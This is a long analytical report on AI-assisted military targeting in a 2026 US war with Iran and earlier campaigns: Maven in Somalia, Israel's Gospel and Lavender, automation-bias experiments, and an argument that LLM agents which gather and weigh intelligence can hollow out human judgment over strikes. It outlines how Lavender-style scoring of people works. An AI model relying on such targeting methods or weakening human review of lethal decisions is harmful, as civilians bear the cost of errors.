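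The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. The participants could then change their answer.

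In the five easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, and the researchers counted switching to an algorithm's wrong answer as automation bias. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 percent and 15 to 21 percent, don't overlap. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young members of the public.

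Military training may explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The cadets' result is based on only 20 mistakes. The public was also a weak comparison group. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, but members of the public got only 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 percent of the easy rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. It is based on nearly as many rounds as the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include those where the algorithm agreed with an answer that was already right and there was nothing to change.

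A bigger difficulty in applying the experiment to Iran is that the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using MSS sees a detector's box and label when she first opens the picture, and the approving officer gets a file that other people have already put together. The experiment measured how often people abandon a judgment they have already made, so it couldn't measure how often people never make one.

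The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people are more likely to accept an automated system's mistakes when it is consistently accurate, because they get used to its being right. People might therefore defer more to military software that is right 98 percent of the time than the cadets did to the algorithm. None of the cadets was ten hours into a shift or had a general waiting for an answer. The experiment is good evidence that people with some training can resist bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often CENTCOM's staff accept it.

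There is no comparable study of officers in combat. Feldstein's figure of 20 seconds is for Lavender, an Israeli system rather than an American one. It comes from an Israeli intelligence source quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds were probably incorrect.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

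American special forces began using Maven's detectors in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
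| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and a higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19. If the average strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

The comparison can't show that Maven caused either change, because too much else changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased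 the number of strikes and deaths. Shabibi acknowledges this, and says the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible.

Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes carried out under the same rules with and without the software. Without that comparison, the figures can't establish that Maven was harmless or that it failed to help, since deaths might have risen further without it. But they are evidence against Palantir's claim, which it repeated to Airwars and The Intercept, that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. If Maven did protect civilians in Somalia, it didn't protect enough of them to offset whatever else was raising deaths.

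The counts have problems too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019. It also gives a total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, and the low end of that range is below the table's 104. The newer study may include a wider set of strikes. In early 2020, the US military acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020).

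Even so, the administration relaxed human control over strikes in Somalia in 2017 by lowering its requirements for how certain and how senior an officer had to be to approve one. People set such requirements to determine how carefully others must check, and relaxing them did not require AI.

### AI agents and the evidence people see

Maven's early detectors marked objects in a picture, and an analyst could look at the same picture. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) worries about a more capable system, an AI agent built on a large language model that gathers and combines intelligence by itself.

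In Davidovic's example, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The AI agent breaks the request into smaller tasks, sends a drone for another look, chooses which of two conflicting sensors to rely on, and takes into account that tree shade misled a camera the day before. It also decides when it has enough evidence and whether to ask a person for help. It then gives the commander an answer and the reasons for it.

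The argument then runs as follows:

1. Rules on military AI call for human judgment for a purpose, such as keeping civilians safe or making someone responsible for mistakes.
2. To serve any such purpose, a person's judgment has to be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another.
3. The choice of target depends largely on how someone gathered, weighed and combined the intelligence.
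4. If an agent did that work, its choices explain the outcome better than the person's approval does.
5. So a person who approves the result isn't exercising the judgment that the rules call for.

Davidovic argues that even when a person makes the final decision, the information they were given can explain why it went wrong. Davidovic compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but anyone who asked why it went wrong would look at what the officer had left out.

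The comparison is good, but it also applies to headquarters without AI. Commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected, and nobody concludes that they exercise no judgment. The argument therefore depends on agents differing from analysts in a way that matters. Davidovic points out that it is hard to see why a language model chose one interpretation over another, and that it makes so many decisions that people could check them only with the help of more AI. A commander can also ask an analyst what she left out and discipline her if she was careless. These differences are real, but they are differences of degree, and they would shrink if agents kept complete records and their operators had to answer for what the agents did.

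This argument is philosophical and doesn't depend on evidence from Iran. Davidovic says it is unclear how much militaries have used such agents. Claude's role in MSS is also uncertain, so it is hard to say how far the argument applies there.

Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic, and recommends testing people and software together and building in limits that a language model can't reinterpret. A House bill from July proposes a simpler safeguard. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

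### People make these mistakes without AI

Defenders of the software can reply that careful human judgment was always less reliable than its admirers suggest. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with three American attacks. A 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Afghanistan killed 42 staff and patients. A 2019 airstrike in support of allies fighting the Islamic State killed dozens of women and children. The victims of a 2021 drone strike in Kabul included an aid worker. In each case people made the decision, and the military called the result a mistake or an accident.

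*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report from the research organization CNA, analyzed thousands of incidents from about 15 years of American operations to find out how civilians were hurt. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops. Software could plausibly have caught the error by comparing the location in the report with the one the pilot selected.

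People can also overrule a computer system when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The crew had the time and authority to overrule the system, and doing so made the outcome worse.

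All of this is a strong reason not to expect fewer civilian deaths from removing AI alone. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem in the Minab case is the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, not whether AI was part of it. The article adds that the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm.

Software that flags a doubtful target is useful only if someone has the time to investigate and the authority to stop the strike. Since this year's changes, MSS can flag inconsistent intelligence, but the reported warnings before Minab suggest commanders sometimes go ahead anyway. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If they are right, better software alone won't fix the problem, and the military would need more reviewers or fewer targets per day.

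### What CENTCOM's records could settle

The military may not always be able to tell afterwards what part AI played in a strike. CENTCOM's technology chief had said that Maven helped find the targets in 85 strikes. CENTCOM's spokesperson first denied that there was any sign of AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, then told Airwars that the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of those 85. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

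The MSS target board should make this easier. If CENTCOM kept the logs from the first 38 days, an investigator with a security clearance could take a random sample of a few hundred targets and find out:

- whether software nominated or ranked the target, or summarized the evidence for it
- when the reviewer opened the file, which original images and reports she opened, and when she approved it
- how many other targets she handled on that shift
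- who raised doubts, who overrode them and how long that took
- whether the target turned out to be what the file said it was

Whether reviewers opened the original images and reports matters more than how long they spent on each target. A reviewer who has been watching live video of a launcher may need only 30 seconds, while a file on a building could stay open for an hour without anyone reading it. If reviewers opened only the summary for most of the targets they approved, they would have approved many targets without understanding the evidence.

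CENTCOM could learn how to interpret its reviewers' rejection rate by planting files with known errors in exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 such files mixed into a normal day's work, their approval of a real target would be meaningful evidence, but if they caught only five, an investigator could infer very little from it, even if they had spent ten minutes on each file. Repeating the exercise at 100 targets a day and then at 1,000 would show how much of their control depends on the pace.

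## Whether this was the first AI war

Less than two weeks after the war began, The Times of London called it "the first AI war" in a headline. IDSA, an Indian defense think tank, also used the phrase in its essay *The First AI War*, and GZERO Media listed Iran after Syria, "the first social media war", and Ukraine, "the first drone war". But the Israeli military had already called its 11-day campaign in Gaza in May 2021 the first AI war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer*.

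The phrase could mean at least five things:

1. the first war in which forces used AI in combat
2. the first war in which AI proposed targets at scale, by the hundreds or thousands
3. the first major campaign in which forces used language models
4. the first war in which AI changed the outcome
5. the first war in which weapons chose targets by themselves

### AI in combat since 2017

US forces were using AI in combat more than eight years before the Iran war. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* described Maven's deployment in December 2017 as the first time the US military had taken an advanced AI system to the battlefield. An officer told a conference covered by Breaking Defense (2018) that by May 2018 the program was working at five or six locations in Africa and the Middle East, and that its software was analyzing video from small ScanEagle drones in Iraq.

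It's less clear how much those early detectors contributed. Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said troops were using them "day in and day out", according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). But Kraus writes that the special forces in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. If the test is whether AI contributed to a particular attack, the 2019 raid on al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle, is a safer first case.

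CENTCOM first tied the technology to a specific set of airstrikes in February 2024. US aircraft had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February, according to CENTCOM (2024), after a drone attack killed three American service members in Jordan. In Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said computer vision had helped narrow down the targets for those strikes, and had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Her staff had tried the algorithms in exercises for about a year and started using them in real operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

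Moore said CENTCOM wasn't using AI to verify targets or fire on them. In exercises in late 2023, it had tested software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, and she said such systems "frequently fell short" of people. But Klare reports that, according to senior officials, MSS helped choose the weapons used in Iran. If so, CENTCOM had come to rely in a war on a kind of software that had done badly in its own tests little more than two years earlier.

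### How Gospel and Lavender worked

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the main reason to doubt that the Iran war was the first in which AI proposed targets at scale. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and it won a military innovation award in 2020, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

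+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* gives the best account of Gospel, based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel processes surveillance data and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected junior members of Hamas. Each target's file gives the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Someone looks at the target before the attack but, according to one former officer, "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

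Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said the military's AI-based targeting center produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 campaign, whereas at times in the past it had found only 50 a year in Gaza. Fifty a year is a poor baseline, because Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to prepare at that rate. But 100 a day was still a lot for a campaign that hit 1,500 targets in total.

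More is known about the method behind Lavender, because Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a very similar tool in a talk in February 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool works roughly like this:

1. Intelligence staff give the software a list of people they already believe are militants.
2. The software searches surveillance data for features those people have in common. These might include their contacts, their chat groups or how often they change phones.
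3. It scores other people in Gaza by how closely they resemble the people on the list.
4. Officers set the score above which someone can become a target.

Engineers call this positive-unlabeled learning because the software gets confirmed examples of militants but not of civilians. A journalist who often phones Hamas officials could therefore look much like a Hamas member to the software, and lowering the threshold would add more such people to the list, along with more real militants.

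Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the reporter Yuval Abraham, whom Democracy Now! interviewed about his investigation. Israel had estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, though the list may also have included members of other groups. At the error rate of about 10 percent that Feldstein gives, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person reached a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military had a tool with this function but couldn't document when or where the military used any of these systems.

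### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said analysts had to check each target independently and commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians case by case.

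The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk. The Jerusalem Post covered what appears to be the same talk and named the speaker as Colonel Yoav. He said his unit started with known groups, calculated each person's close circle, ranked the results and set thresholds. These methods helped produce 200 new targets in May 2021, including at least two Hamas commanders. Ranking people by how much they resemble militants is a form of prediction, even if Lavender only stores such scores and people make every later decision.

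RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says outsiders can't fully check the reporting unless the IDF opens its systems to them. But the second test doesn't depend on Lavender, because the IDF itself said in November 2023 that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Israel was then hitting targets faster than US forces later averaged in Iran, so AI was helping to propose targets at scale more than two years before the Iran war.

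The war in Ukraine is another earlier case, since the 18th Airborne Corps was already using Maven in 2022 to help pass possible targets to Ukraine. Chatham House reports that both sides in that war now use AI to help select targets. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister said in 2025 that AI analyzed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, picked out targets and put them on a map. According to Airwars, snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to reduce Maven's accuracy, which can fall below 30 percent in deserts.

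### Language models before the Iran war

The Iran war's strongest claim to being a first rests on the use of Claude, but the US military had reportedly used Claude the month before the war. Airwars describes its use in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, in which US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Kraus says only that Maven "reportedly" supported the raid, while *The Iran Case and Evolution of AI in Battlefield Operations*, from the Turkish think tank SETA, presents this as fact. None of the three sources explains what the software did. The raid was not a major campaign, so it doesn't rule out the Iran war as the first major campaign in which the US military used Claude.

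The earlier war in Gaza might have been the first AI war. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, examined internal company data and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. That ratio is large partly because it compares wartime use with a single week of peacetime use, which may have been very low.

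An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He could then search the text for exchanges such as people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to find a location. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by bad machine translations of Arabic into Hebrew.

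The company data showed heavy use of OpenAI's models but not which ones. Some may have been language models like the one behind ChatGPT, while others may only have turned speech into text. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft confirmed supplying the military with AI but denied that anyone had used it to harm people in Gaza.

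Israel probably used language models for intelligence work in a major campaign before the United States did. Mednick and colleagues write that the technology also helped Israel track and kill alleged militants in Lebanon. In Iran, the US military had a general language model inside its main software for planning strikes, which neither Israeli campaign is known to have had.

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is the hardest case to judge. O'Connor reports that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the United States and Israel had used AI as "an instrument of aggression" in both that war and the current one. Darzi is not a neutral source. Israel probably kept using its existing AI tools in June 2025, but this is an inference from its having little reason to stop.

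### Did AI change an outcome or choose targets by itself?

Showing that AI changed the outcome of a war means showing that the war would have gone differently without it. In Iran, the most obvious event to test this way is the killing of Khamenei. IDSA and SETA credit AI with combining data from hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to work out where he would be. SETA says it took about 60 seconds to identify and strike the target, but IDSA describes years of collecting camera footage, so AI would have been the last step in a long intelligence operation. Israel carried out the strike, so it is little evidence of Maven's effect. Iran's government survived under Khamenei's son, and the war had no settled outcome in December 2026.

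The argument that AI changed how a war was fought is stronger for Gaza than for Iran. +972 Magazine's sources said that in 2014 and 2021, after days or weeks of hitting 100 to 200 targets a day, the Israeli air force had run out of targets with military value. In 2023 it still had targets after nearly two months. Gospel could be the reason, but the military had also begun to bomb the homes of lower-ranking militants and to accept many more civilian deaths, which would have lengthened the target list without any new software. By contrast, the United States had reportedly almost exhausted its target list for Iran by July.

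Nobody has shown that a weapon chose its own target in Iran. IDSA says the LUCAS attack drones have AI for autonomous and swarm maneuvers, but gives no evidence that they picked targets. Kraus mentions an American drone in development that selects and fires at ships. If automatic air defenses count, Patriot and Aegis were selecting targets decades before this war. The first offensive weapon to do so is more likely to have been used in Ukraine, where jamming gives both sides a reason to build drones that don't need an operator. RTÉ reports that the United States experimented there with autonomous weapons on jet skis and drones.

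### Who uses the label, and the case for it

Sankar has an interest in such a label because his company sells the software. The Israeli military also had an interest in 2021, when it was trying to present itself as a modern, data-driven force. The EurAsian Times reported that an intelligence officer called AI "a key component and power multiplier" in that year's military campaign.

Opponents of the war have reasons to emphasize AI too. Iran has accused the United States of using Maven and Claude against it, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026), and the charge supports its wider argument that the war is illegal. IDSA uses the label to argue for stronger limits on military AI. News outlets get a better headline from "first" than from "largest so far". These motives don't make the label wrong, but they help explain why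 people used it before anyone had compared the Iran war with earlier ones.

The best case for calling this the first AI war is that the world's most powerful military used AI across a whole campaign, struck more than 13,000 targets, and had a language model in its planning software. RTÉ calls it the first time the United States has used AI in war on such a scale. Analysts cited in The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) describe AI's role as central rather than supporting, but they call Iran only "one of the first" such wars.

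SETA makes the best case against calling this the first AI war. It argues that armies had tested these methods in Ukraine and Gaza and then used them more systematically in Iran, which makes Iran a "new threshold" rather than a first. The label also suggests that both sides fought with AI. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that Iran almost certainly used AI in cyber operations and propaganda, but says nobody has independently confirmed that it used AI on the battlefield. The war in Ukraine fits the label better in that respect, because both sides have used AI on the battlefield there.

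*The Iran War* (2026) describes the conflict as partly a war against the AI industry, because Iran struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf and threatened the staff of American AI companies. According to IDSA, Iranian drones allegedly hit three of Amazon's six data facilities in the United Arab Emirates. The conflict might therefore also be the first AI war in the sense that the AI industry was a target.

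### Which tests Iran passes

The table shows whether each thing happened in each case, as far as public evidence goes.

| Case | AI in combat | Proposed targets at scale | Language models | Changed the outcome | Weapons chose targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, from 2017 | Yes | Not shown | No | Not shown | No evidence |
| Gaza, May 2021 | Yes | Yes, by Kochavi's account | No evidence | Not shown | No evidence |
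| Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not shown | Possible |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Probably, for intelligence | Not shown | No evidence |
| US strikes in the Middle East, early 2024 | Yes | No, about 85 targets in the main attack | No evidence | Not shown | No evidence |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Yes | Probably | Probably, for intelligence | Not shown | No evidence |
| Iran, June 2025 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Not shown | No evidence |
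| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Reportedly | No, a single raid | Reportedly | Not shown | No evidence |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside MSS | Not shown | No evidence |

The 2026 war was not the first in which forces used AI in combat. Israel had used AI to propose targets at scale by late 2023, and probably by 2021. There is no good evidence that AI decided the outcome of the 2026 war or that any weapon in it chose its own targets.

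The Iran war was probably the first major campaign in which the attacker's main targeting software included a language model, but probably not the first in which a military used one at all. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because little is known about Israel's systems. Israel used OpenAI models in 2024, and if any of them ranked targets or drafted strike plans, Gaza would be the first by that measure too.

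## Whether faster targeting served US war aims

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the war was still unresolved in December. It is harder to judge whether the strikes worked because American leaders gave more than one purpose for them.

### What the United States wanted

In an address on 28 February, President Trump said US forces would destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry and "annihilate" its navy. He said they would also stop its allied armed groups from destabilizing the region and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon (Fortune, *Trump urges Iranians to take over your government*, 2026). He told Iranians that the government would be theirs to take once the bombing was over. Dawn's *Trump vows to 'annihilate' Iran's navy and missile sites* (2026) lists toppling the regime among his goals, though he was asking Iranians to do it.

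Two days later, Reuters' *Ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs* (2026) described the objectives he had given as "sometimes conflicting". In April, the White House's *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) said they had never changed. Officials kept naming the missiles and the navy, but the other objectives changed. Trump added the protection of allies such as Israel and Saudi Arabia in March. Price's *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) noted that by August a main goal was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The strait had been open before the war, so the United States was now trying to undo Iran's response to the US attack.

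Trump first predicted a war of four to five weeks. On 19 August he announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare and Isolation", according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026), and economic pressure largely replaced new strikes for a time.

### CENTCOM's claim of success

Admiral Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 May that his forces had "achieved our military objectives" in less than 40 days, according to the War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*. The three objectives he named were to degrade Iran's ballistic missiles, drones and navy, along with the industry behind each, as Breaking Defense reported in *Iran's Navy won't rebuild for 5 to 10 years* (2026).

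These objectives are much narrower than Trump's. Iran could lose most of its navy and keep its uranium, its government and its hold on the strait. "Degrade" is also a weaker goal than "annihilate". A military commander can reasonably take on only the goals that bombing can achieve, but Cooper could then be right while most of the president's aims remained unmet.

The claim that faster targeting served US war aims is best supported by the damage to Iran's navy and air force. In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Cooper (2026) reported that 161 vessels had been destroyed and that Iran's air force, which used to fly 30 to 100 sorties a day, was flying none.

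His figures for the arms industry are less clear. He wrote that US forces had "damaged or destroyed" over 85 percent of it, but told the senators it was degraded by 90 percent. The War Department quotes him as saying 90 percent was "destroyed". The difference between damaged and destroyed matters because Iran can repair a damaged factory.

Cooper conceded that Iran could still strike its neighbors but called this ability "very moderate, if not small", according to Army Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026). He rejected reports that US intelligence thought Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

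### Iran's missiles in November

Two estimates from November suggest those reports may have been more accurate than Cooper allowed. A Western intelligence assessment estimated that Iran had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles and was producing about 50 a month, roughly half the prewar rate, according to Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that American agencies estimated 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, told the Journal that even 1,500 would be more than half of the estimated prewar arsenal.

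Both estimates are rough. The American officials had low confidence in theirs, and Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, called the public estimates "all over the map". But they are hard to reconcile with Trump's mid-May claim that 82 percent of Iran's missiles were gone. If 1,500 is more than half of the prewar arsenal, Iran started with fewer than 3,000 and, by Trump's figure, had at most 540 left in May. Six months of production at 50 a month would bring that to at most 840.

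Trump's figure may have been too high, or Iran may have dug some missiles out. Cooper wrote that US forces had "destroyed or buried" much of the arsenal, and Iran could recover a missile from a blocked tunnel by clearing the entrance.

Cooper's claim that the strikes set Iran's missile program back by years is better supported. If Iran had about 3,000 missiles before the war and has 1,700 now, replacing the missing 1,300 at 50 a month would take more than two years. Replacing them may take longer, because Iran has been building missiles largely from stored components, which will eventually run out.

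### The strait and the other aims

Iran also kept attacking. *As officials again say Iran war could soon end* (Price, 2026) reports that in early June Iranian drones and missiles killed people in Kuwait and briefly closed its main airport, and that Iran also attacked Bahrain and Jordan. In late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to use the Strait of Hormuz. The strait carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war and has been largely closed since, though Trump in August called it "a very functioning strait".

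The nuclear aim was also unresolved. In August, Iran was still believed to have about 970 pounds of enriched uranium under three sites that the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025. Trump had also promised that Iran's allied groups would no longer be able to destabilize the region, but Hezbollah's leader has refused to disarm, and in October the Houthis in Yemen launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia. The attack doesn't disprove Cooper's testimony that these groups were cut off from Iran's weapons and support, because the Houthis may have been using old stocks.

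The best evidence that the bombing helped with the larger aims is the memorandum of 17 June, in which Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The deal also called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium. Iran may not have signed without the damage of the first 38 days, but by then it was also under a naval blockade, which was lifted in return. The deal collapsed within weeks, as the April ceasefire had.

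### Why a count of targets doesn't measure success

Feldstein told O'Connor that an "excessive focus on operational outputs" had compromised the chance of a meaningful victory. Outputs are things the military does, such as bombing a missile depot, while results are changes in what Iran can do or is willing to do. Cooper's testimony lists many outputs and gives some damage figures, which are closer to results. The table compares these with what Iran could still do later.

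| Type of target | Strikes, by Cooper's count | Damage he reported | What Iran still had or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | More than 450 | "Much" destroyed or buried | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles in November |
| Arms factories | More than 1,450 | Over 85 percent damaged or destroyed | About 50 new missiles a month in November |
| Drone units and storage | About 800 | "Much" of the long-range drones destroyed or buried | Possibly thousands of attack drones in November |
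| Naval mines | More than 700 | Over 90 percent of 8,000 mines eliminated | Strait still largely closed in August |
| Command and control | More than 2,000 | "Leadership vacuums, paralysis" and confusion | Still attacking US forces in November |

A military can eliminate most of an enemy's mines and still fail to restore shipping. If US forces eliminated 90 percent of 8,000 mines, up to 800 were left, and even a handful may be enough for a shipping company to keep its tankers away.

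The same goes for attacks on ships. Suppose, using invented figures, that Iran had a 10 percent chance of hitting a tanker on each trip through the strait, and bombing cut this to 1 percent. CENTCOM could truthfully report a 90 percent reduction, but a tanker that made 50 trips would still have about a 40 percent chance of being hit at least once, and few owners would accept that. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports Cooper's view that Iran's ability to stop commerce was "dramatically degraded", which can be true even if hardly any tankers use the strait.

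The MSS target board records outputs and damage, but not whether Iran launched fewer missiles the next day or whether more ships got through. Commanders can get launch and transit counts elsewhere, and these measure progress better than the number of cards in the "complete" column.

### When the targets ran out in July

In July, after two weeks of strikes around the strait, Cooper advised the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House to stop them, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). He said the strikes had significantly degraded Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets had been "mostly exhausted". Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

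The original report is narrower than O'Connor's summary, which gives the impression that US forces had almost run out of targets in all of Iran. Cooper also said that 20 percent of the targets designated for Operation Epic Fury remained unstruck, and that striking them was a possible next step if Trump wanted to resume major combat. The exhausted list was therefore almost certainly the one for the campaign around the strait.

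If the 13,000 targets struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left. If only the roughly 9,000 planned targets count, since nobody could have listed the targets of opportunity in advance, about 2,250 were left. At the average pace of the first 38 days, US forces could have struck all the remaining targets in ten days or less under either estimate.

The remaining targets were probably hard to hit. In May, Pentagon planners were preparing a new list that included hardened underground sites and scattered mobile launchers, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026). Better detectors can help find a launcher on a road, but not one inside a mountain.

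Even where MSS can find targets quickly, speed has a limit if Iran can replace what it loses. The number of launchers in the field settles at roughly:

launchers in the field = new launchers per day × average days each one survives

If Iran brings out ten launchers a day and US forces take three days to find and strike each one, about 30 will be out at any time. Cutting that time to one day leaves about ten. MSS is built to deliver this kind of improvement, but the number won't reach zero unless Iran runs out of launchers or decides to stop. Iran now uses drones and small boats with machine guns against ships, and these are cheap to replace.

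The other way to get more targets is to broaden the definition of a target. A week after the pause, Trump was seriously considering attacks on energy sites and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026). Software could list Iran's power stations in minutes, but a faster search doesn't help answer the legal and political question of whether to bomb them.

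Critics worry that software that always offers more targets will keep commanders bombing. The first weeks of the war provide some support for this. Trump told Axios (2026) on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left" to target, and US forces went on to strike another 7,500 targets. In July, though, the commander with the most access to MSS considered what further strikes would achieve and recommended stopping.

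### The case for speed

Defenders of the software can answer that political leaders chose the war's aims and decided when to start and stop, so the software shouldn't be judged by whether the US won. If bombing couldn't achieve those aims, a slower targeting system would have failed too, possibly with greater losses, because launchers that survived longer would have given Iran more time to fire at bases and cities.

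The figures offer some support for this. During Operation Epic Fury, air defenses intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 attack drones, by Cooper's count, and 13 American service members died. Missile interceptions averaged about 40 a day. If US forces had needed two more weeks to do the same damage, and Iran had kept firing at that rate, defenders would have had to stop about 550 more missiles. Iran might not have sustained that rate, but interceptors were scarce. By July, General Caine was privately warning Trump and Hegseth that a shortage could make it harder to protect American forces and allies.

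Cooper, however, called the shared air defense network the "primary reason" that Iran's missiles and drones did far less harm than intended. The argument for faster targeting also applies mainly to weapons that Iran was about to use. By Cooper's count, only about 9 percent of strikes were on missiles, drones, or the places that stored or launched them. Strikes on radars and command posts may also have saved lives by protecting pilots or disrupting attacks.

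The case for faster targeting is much weaker for factories. At the prewar production rate of about 100 missiles a month, delaying strikes on every missile factory by a week would have given Iran around 25 more missiles. That is a real disadvantage, but planners could have used the week to check more than a thousand fixed targets.

### What AI can take credit or blame for

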